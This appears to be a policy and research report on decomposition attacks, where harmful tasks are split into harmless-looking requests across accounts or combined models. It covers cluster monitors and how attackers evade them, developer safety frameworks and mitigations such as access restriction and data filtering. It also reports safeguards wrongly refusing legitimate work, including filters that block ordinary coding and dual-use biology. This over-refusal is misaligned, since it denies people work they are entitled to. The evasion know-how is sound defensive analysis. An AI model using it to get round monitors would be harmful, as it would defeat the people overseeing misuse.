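The cluster monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With the larger amount of harmless traffic, time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. This measure counts a missed attack as caught at the end, so some of the gain comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner, though both reduce how much attackers get done.

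These false-positive rates are per conversation, so a regular user's chance of being wrongly refused at least once grows with use. At 1.5%, someone with 50 harmless conversations would have about an even chance of at least one wrongful refusal, if the errors were independent. People whose work resembles an attack would probably be wrongly refused much more often.

The monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a large provider could easily have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps with distributed attacks but doesn't solve the problem. Unexpectedly, it also caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, because people tend to reuse variations of the same jailbreak.

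### When different people send the same requests

The cluster monitor can find requests that are related by subject, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that the requests alone aren't always enough to determine whether the answers go to the same person.

Three accounts might each ask for one harmless piece of a harmful task. One person may control all three and combine the answers privately, or the accounts may belong to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. If the requests, their timing and everything else the provider can observe are identical in both cases, any monitor must treat them the same way and will be wrong in one of them.

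A more intelligent monitor has the same problem. Even if it correctly identified the purpose of each request, examined the model's answers and stored every past conversation, all of that information would be identical in both cases. The provider needs evidence from outside the requests and answers, such as a reliable link between accounts or information about what happened to the answers afterwards.

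Sun and colleagues also worked out what stopping attacks costs when attackers and honest users are indistinguishable. If each attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest success rate to which a provider can hold its least protected task is

lowest success rate = max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the number of harmless requests that the provider expects to refuse and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. Suppose there is one harmful task, and for each attacker ten honest users want the piece in least demand. D is then 10. To stop half of the attacks, the provider has to refuse five of those ten honest requests.

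Blocking one piece of a harmful task disrupts honest users least when few of them need that piece. A task that depends on unusual knowledge is therefore much easier to prevent than one made up entirely of common questions. This gives a practical basis to Glukhov and colleagues' idea of looking for information bottlenecks. The best bottleneck to block is information that attackers can't do without and hardly anyone else wants.

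Account history can also help a monitor distinguish attackers from honest users who request the same pieces. In one of the paper's simulations, honest users had stable, recognisable accounts, while the attackers' requests came from unfamiliar ones. An ideal monitor could then stop every attack by refusing about 0.8% of the harmless requests for those pieces. When the honest requests also came from unfamiliar accounts, it had to refuse 17.5%. Most of the harmless requests refused would therefore come from newcomers with no history.

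The team then tested versions of eight monitors on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work. The monitors were allowed to refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best monitor within both limits let 97.6% of the attacks succeed. The adapted version of Brown and colleagues' cluster monitor stopped none. *TwinGate*, an earlier system with the same lead author as the new study, also stopped none at its chosen setting. Settings that stopped more attacks while staying within the 1% limit blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

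Differences in the harmless traffic may explain why these results seem to contradict the cluster monitor's success. Brown and colleagues mixed attacks with general coding and web tasks, so a group of related suspicious conversations stood out. Sun and colleagues included many honest requests for the same pieces the attackers wanted. They also adapted the monitors to evaluate requests without some of the evidence the original versions used, such as an agent's actions.

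Real traffic probably lies between these conditions and varies by subject. In a separate set of tasks, with only one matching harmless request for each piece, two of the monitors let about 40% and 65% of attacks succeed. At the highest density of matching requests, every monitor that stayed within the limits let through more than 99%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data don't show how often people pool answers, so nobody outside the providers can say which condition is more realistic.

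### What monitoring costs other users

A monitor that looks across requests has to store them, and people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists consent, retention, access and auditing among the problems a provider would have to solve before using the paper's search system. Searching across accounts is more intrusive than keeping a record for one user, because an innocent person's questions can become evidence in a judgement about someone else. Clustering in Brown and colleagues' design reduces how much text the reviewing model reads, but the system still has to process every conversation to form the clusters.

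The errors would also affect some users more than others. Legitimate research and software projects involve many related technical questions, often asked over weeks and in several sessions. A university class with a security assignment could send similar, suspicious-looking requests from dozens of accounts. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* warns that its own system could combine unrelated past questions into an apparently harmful plan. A user refused for this reason might not know which old question caused the refusal, and rewording the latest one wouldn't necessarily help.

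A provider can limit the damage by responding to weak signals with closer review and refusing requests only on stronger evidence. It could also limit the most intrusive monitoring to a few subjects where misuse would be especially serious. Both measures fit the results better than automatic blocking across a whole service. Checking users' identities would supply some of the outside evidence that Sun and colleagues call for, but it would also reduce privacy and access.

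Each of these monitors also covers only one company's traffic, so none would have the full set of questions if a person used several providers. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the cases in its September 2026 report with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. That can help another company recognise a known group, but only after somebody has noticed the group. To link harmless-looking questions as they arrive, companies would have to pool live records of what their users ask, which would intrude on privacy far more than any monitor in these tests.

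## How developers test and release models that others can combine

A provider can't monitor an open-weight model running on someone else's computer, but it could download that model and test it in combination with a new model of its own before releasing the new one. Jones and colleagues called for such testing in 2024. The leading developers' published policies still focus on one model at a time.

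### What the policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not require testing Claude with another company's model or an open-weight one. Its standard for chemical and biological weapons is that a developer should argue convincingly that its products will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This is broad enough to cover someone who gets harmless answers from Claude and finishes the work elsewhere. The safeguards that the policy expects a developer to need are limits on the model's behaviour, detection of rule-breaking, resistance to jailbreaks and protection against theft, but a well-chosen harmless question can pass all of them.

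Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes slightly closer. Google's testers try to add suitable software and computing time so that they also assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model". An orchestrator that consults Gemini could be such a system. But the passage doesn't mention other developers' models, and a tester could satisfy it by giving Gemini a few ordinary tools.

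OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and bases safeguards on the level a model reaches. In May 2026, OpenAI described this framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The same day, it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements and applies risk assessments to OpenAI's own deployed models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 wording may change.

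The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk. This gives a regulator grounds to ask about combinations of models, but it doesn't require developers to run a particular test.

### What the system cards measure

A system card is the testing report a developer publishes with a new model. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes an exercise in which teams worked on difficult scientific scenarios with the model's help. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In the biology scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have finished within the 16-hour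 limit without Mythos. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

These figures describe what skilled people think they gained from one model with loose safeguards. To measure a combination, the same exercise would need one group using an unrestricted open-weight model and another using that model plus Fable, the guarded version of Mythos. The difference between the two groups' results would be Fable's uplift.

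One result in the system cards does involve two models. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the older Claude model that handles flagged requests. Tests of the main model alone would have missed those failures. But Anthropic can repair either model because it controls both, whereas it can't repair a model that an attacker has downloaded.

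Testing a model without its safeguards also covers part of the problem. If a strong model can't do a task even with its refusals off, a guarded version that is given only fragments of the task is unlikely to enable a weak model to do it, though there may be exceptions when the weak model has some ability the strong one lacks. A claim that a model is incapable of serious harm should therefore hold fairly well when the model is combined with others. Safety claims that rest on refusals and filters, such as Fable's, are less secure, because the model is known to have the dangerous ability and it is unclear how much of it users can extract in pieces.

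### Marginal risk

The *marginal risk* of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people can already do. If an unprotected model already offers the same dangerous help, a second one may add very little. Google argues in its framework that when other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the marginal risk of a Google release is "likely low".

That reasoning treats other models as substitutes for the new one, but models used in combination are complements, so the presence of other models can make the new one more dangerous. Varying the open-weight model in the earlier toy calculation, which has three hard steps and one harmful step, shows both effects.

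| Best compliant open-weight model | Attacker's chance without the strong model | Attacker's chance with it | Strong model's marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 30% on each hard step | 2.4% | 65.6% | 63.2 points |
| 80% on each hard step | 46.1% | 65.6% | 19.5 points |
| 90% on each hard step | 65.6% | 65.6% | 0 points |

The strong model is the same in every row, but its marginal risk jumps when the first compliant open-weight model appears, then shrinks as open-weight models improve and attackers need less help from it. A developer who tested the strong model under the top row's conditions would have found no risk, and that finding would be badly out of date by the second row.

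The last row shows a problem with relying on marginal risk alone. Before the 90% open-weight model came out, attackers could already succeed 65.6% of the time by combining the strong model with a weaker one, so the new model's developer could truthfully say that its release added nothing. After the release, the strong model's developer could truthfully say the same about its own model, even though attackers would still succeed about two-thirds of the time.

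Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total risk. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and defends a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to it, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

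Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower in view of the risks from other systems. This definition doesn't cover cases where another company's model makes Claude more dangerous, though the comparison with competitors could still reveal such a case if someone checked for it.

The emphasis on other developers is fairly new at Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them, but OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than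 that developer.

Some of the thresholds use much older baselines. Google measures the additional harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses, as an example, a baseline world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a danger in the calculation even if every new model shares it, but it leaves out the open-weight models that an attacker would use today.

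### When to test again

Neither Anthropic's nor Google's policy automatically requires retesting an existing model when a new open-weight model is released. Google looks for meaningful new capabilities in later versions of its own models, and may update its assessments after incidents. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A risk report could take account of a new open-weight model, but that model may have been public for months by then.

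Russinovich and colleagues found that the same consultant could be nearly useless to one orchestrator and valuable to another, which is a good reason to test again when new orchestrators appear. Instead of repeating the full evaluation, a developer could keep a fixed set of difficult tasks and, whenever a much better open-weight model is released, run that model on them with and without access to the developer's own guarded model. Most releases would probably change little. The developer would be looking for a weak model that can complete a task using fragments of the strong model's answers that earlier weak models couldn't use.

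### Why not just wait for a better open-weight model?

An attacker may find it easier to wait for a better open-weight model than to combine models. On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Anyone willing to wait that long could download a single unrestricted model and avoid having to split the task or risk losing an account.

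This is a serious objection, and some experiments support it. On DecompBench's split tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.3 did slightly better than two leading closed models. On the 2025 biology questions, a large open-weight model on its own did better than a small one that queried GPT-5.

The usual reply is that the newest abilities are most dangerous during the gap, before defenders have adapted. In 2026, Anthropic first gave a Mythos-class model to only a handful of organisations, then released a guarded public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If open-weight models took six months to catch up in cybersecurity, the public would have at least three months with access to the guarded model but no unrestricted equivalent. Each new generation of closed models can create another such gap.

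How much the gap matters depends on the harm. A software flaw that attackers could exploit today may be fixed within six months, so early access matters a lot. Someone who plans a biological attack over several years loses much less by waiting. Raschka's figure is based on general benchmarks, and open-weight models could be further behind or closer on a particular dangerous skill.

Comparing a pair of models with an open-weight model used alone would largely settle whether splitting a task helps an attacker. Splitting usually loses some performance, so the pair will do worse than the strong model would without its refusals. If the pair does about as well as a closed model from four months earlier, for example, it is more useful to the attacker only if open-weight models are more than four months behind closed ones. Developers could measure both delays on the same hard tasks, separately for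 biology and cybersecurity, and repeat the test as new models come out.

Even if the objection is right, it isn't very reassuring. Combinations would add little because unrestricted models soon catch up, so refusals on closed models would delay misuse by a few months at most.

### Restricting the strongest capabilities

If a developer can't reliably recognise harmful requests, it can instead restrict who gets help in a dangerous field. Anthropic, for example, requires organisations to apply for Mythos through verification programmes, which it recently expanded. An anonymous attacker then can't use Mythos as the strong model that answers the hard, specialised pieces of a task, even if the questions look innocent.

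The protection covers only the restricted field. A hacking project may depend on ordinary programming, and a weapons project on ordinary chemistry. Few developers would want to verify everyone who asks about either subject. An approved user could also misuse the access or lose control of an account.

No one has directly tested how much verified access reduces the success of combining models. The best indirect evidence comes from the Microsoft biology experiments, where consultation tended to help least in the stages where OpenAI's filters blocked many of the questions, although the filters may not have been the only cause. The theory of unlinkable identities also supports restricting knowledge that few honest users need.

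Restrictions also have to cover every way of accessing the model. Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, which included 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer that exempts contractors needs another way to detect misuse, even though they are a smaller group than the public and the developer knows them better.

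The restrictions hinder legitimate users. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1. paddo attributes the difference to cyber safeguards that reacted to tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

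In biology, the restrictions now mostly hinder researchers in a few specialties. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Fable's filters still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology after Anthropic loosened them in August. A researcher at a large institute can apply for Mythos, but students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate, and they have no equally good alternative.

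### Making refusals harder to remove

Tamper resistance targets the other model in the combination, the compliant one that directs the work and carries out the harmful step. An attacker would have more trouble finding such a model if nobody could remove an open-weight model's refusals.

Efforts to make models resist harmful retraining have so far worked poorly. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, noted that existing methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of such retraining, which is very few. All four orchestrators in the Microsoft experiments had also lost their refusals.

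A breakthrough in tamper resistance would also come too late for the models that attackers have already downloaded. The harmful step in a combination is supposed to be easy, so one of those old models could do it. Tamper resistance would help most if combining the answers took a very capable model, because attackers would then need a recent one.

How much the method affects ordinary users depends on whether it blocks only harmful changes. If it also blocked legitimate retraining, there would be much less reason to publish the weights.

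### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter dangerous material out of a model's training text. This reduces what the attacker can do without help if the model is open-weight, and what the model can reveal in its answers if it is closed.

O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data without material related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the removed subject. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

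They also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, as an orchestrator does with a consultant's answers. Filtering would therefore make the weak model more dependent on the strong one without necessarily making it worse at using help. In the toy calculation, a filtered model would be back in the row with 30% on each hard step, where the strong model's marginal risk is highest. Filtering open-weight models still leaves an attacker without a strong model much worse off, but it works better when closed models also restrict the missing knowledge.

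Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove specialised texts on dangerous biology, but the skills for attacking software overlap so much with ordinary programming that removing them would ruin a coding assistant. Even in biology, researchers in the filtered fields would get a less knowledgeable model. They could partly make up for this by giving the model the missing papers, but an attacker could get around the filter the same way.

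### Sharing what companies learn about threats

Sharing information could help companies connect the questions that an attacker spreads across several providers, but it would not show them the work that the attacker does with a private model.

Companies can share a known group's addresses and payment details, which could help another provider find the group's accounts quickly. They can also share descriptions of new methods, which could help everyone improve their tests without revealing what any customer asked. Anthropic also plans to identify the most worrying routes to novel chemical and biological weapons and share them with policymakers, along with recommendations for early detection. If a route depends on something outside the AI service, such as equipment or materials, authorities could watch for it no matter how many models had supplied the instructions.

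Google's commitment to disclosure is narrower. If one of its models reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google aims to tell the appropriate authorities where that would help. This could warn governments about a dangerous release, but it doesn't give companies a way to link one suspicious user's questions across their services.

There is little evidence that sharing information between companies works, and there are no published figures for how many attacks it has stopped. The effect on legitimate users depends on what is shared. Sharing attack methods barely affects them, but a wrongly shared account identifier could get an innocent person banned by several companies at once, with no obvious place to appeal.
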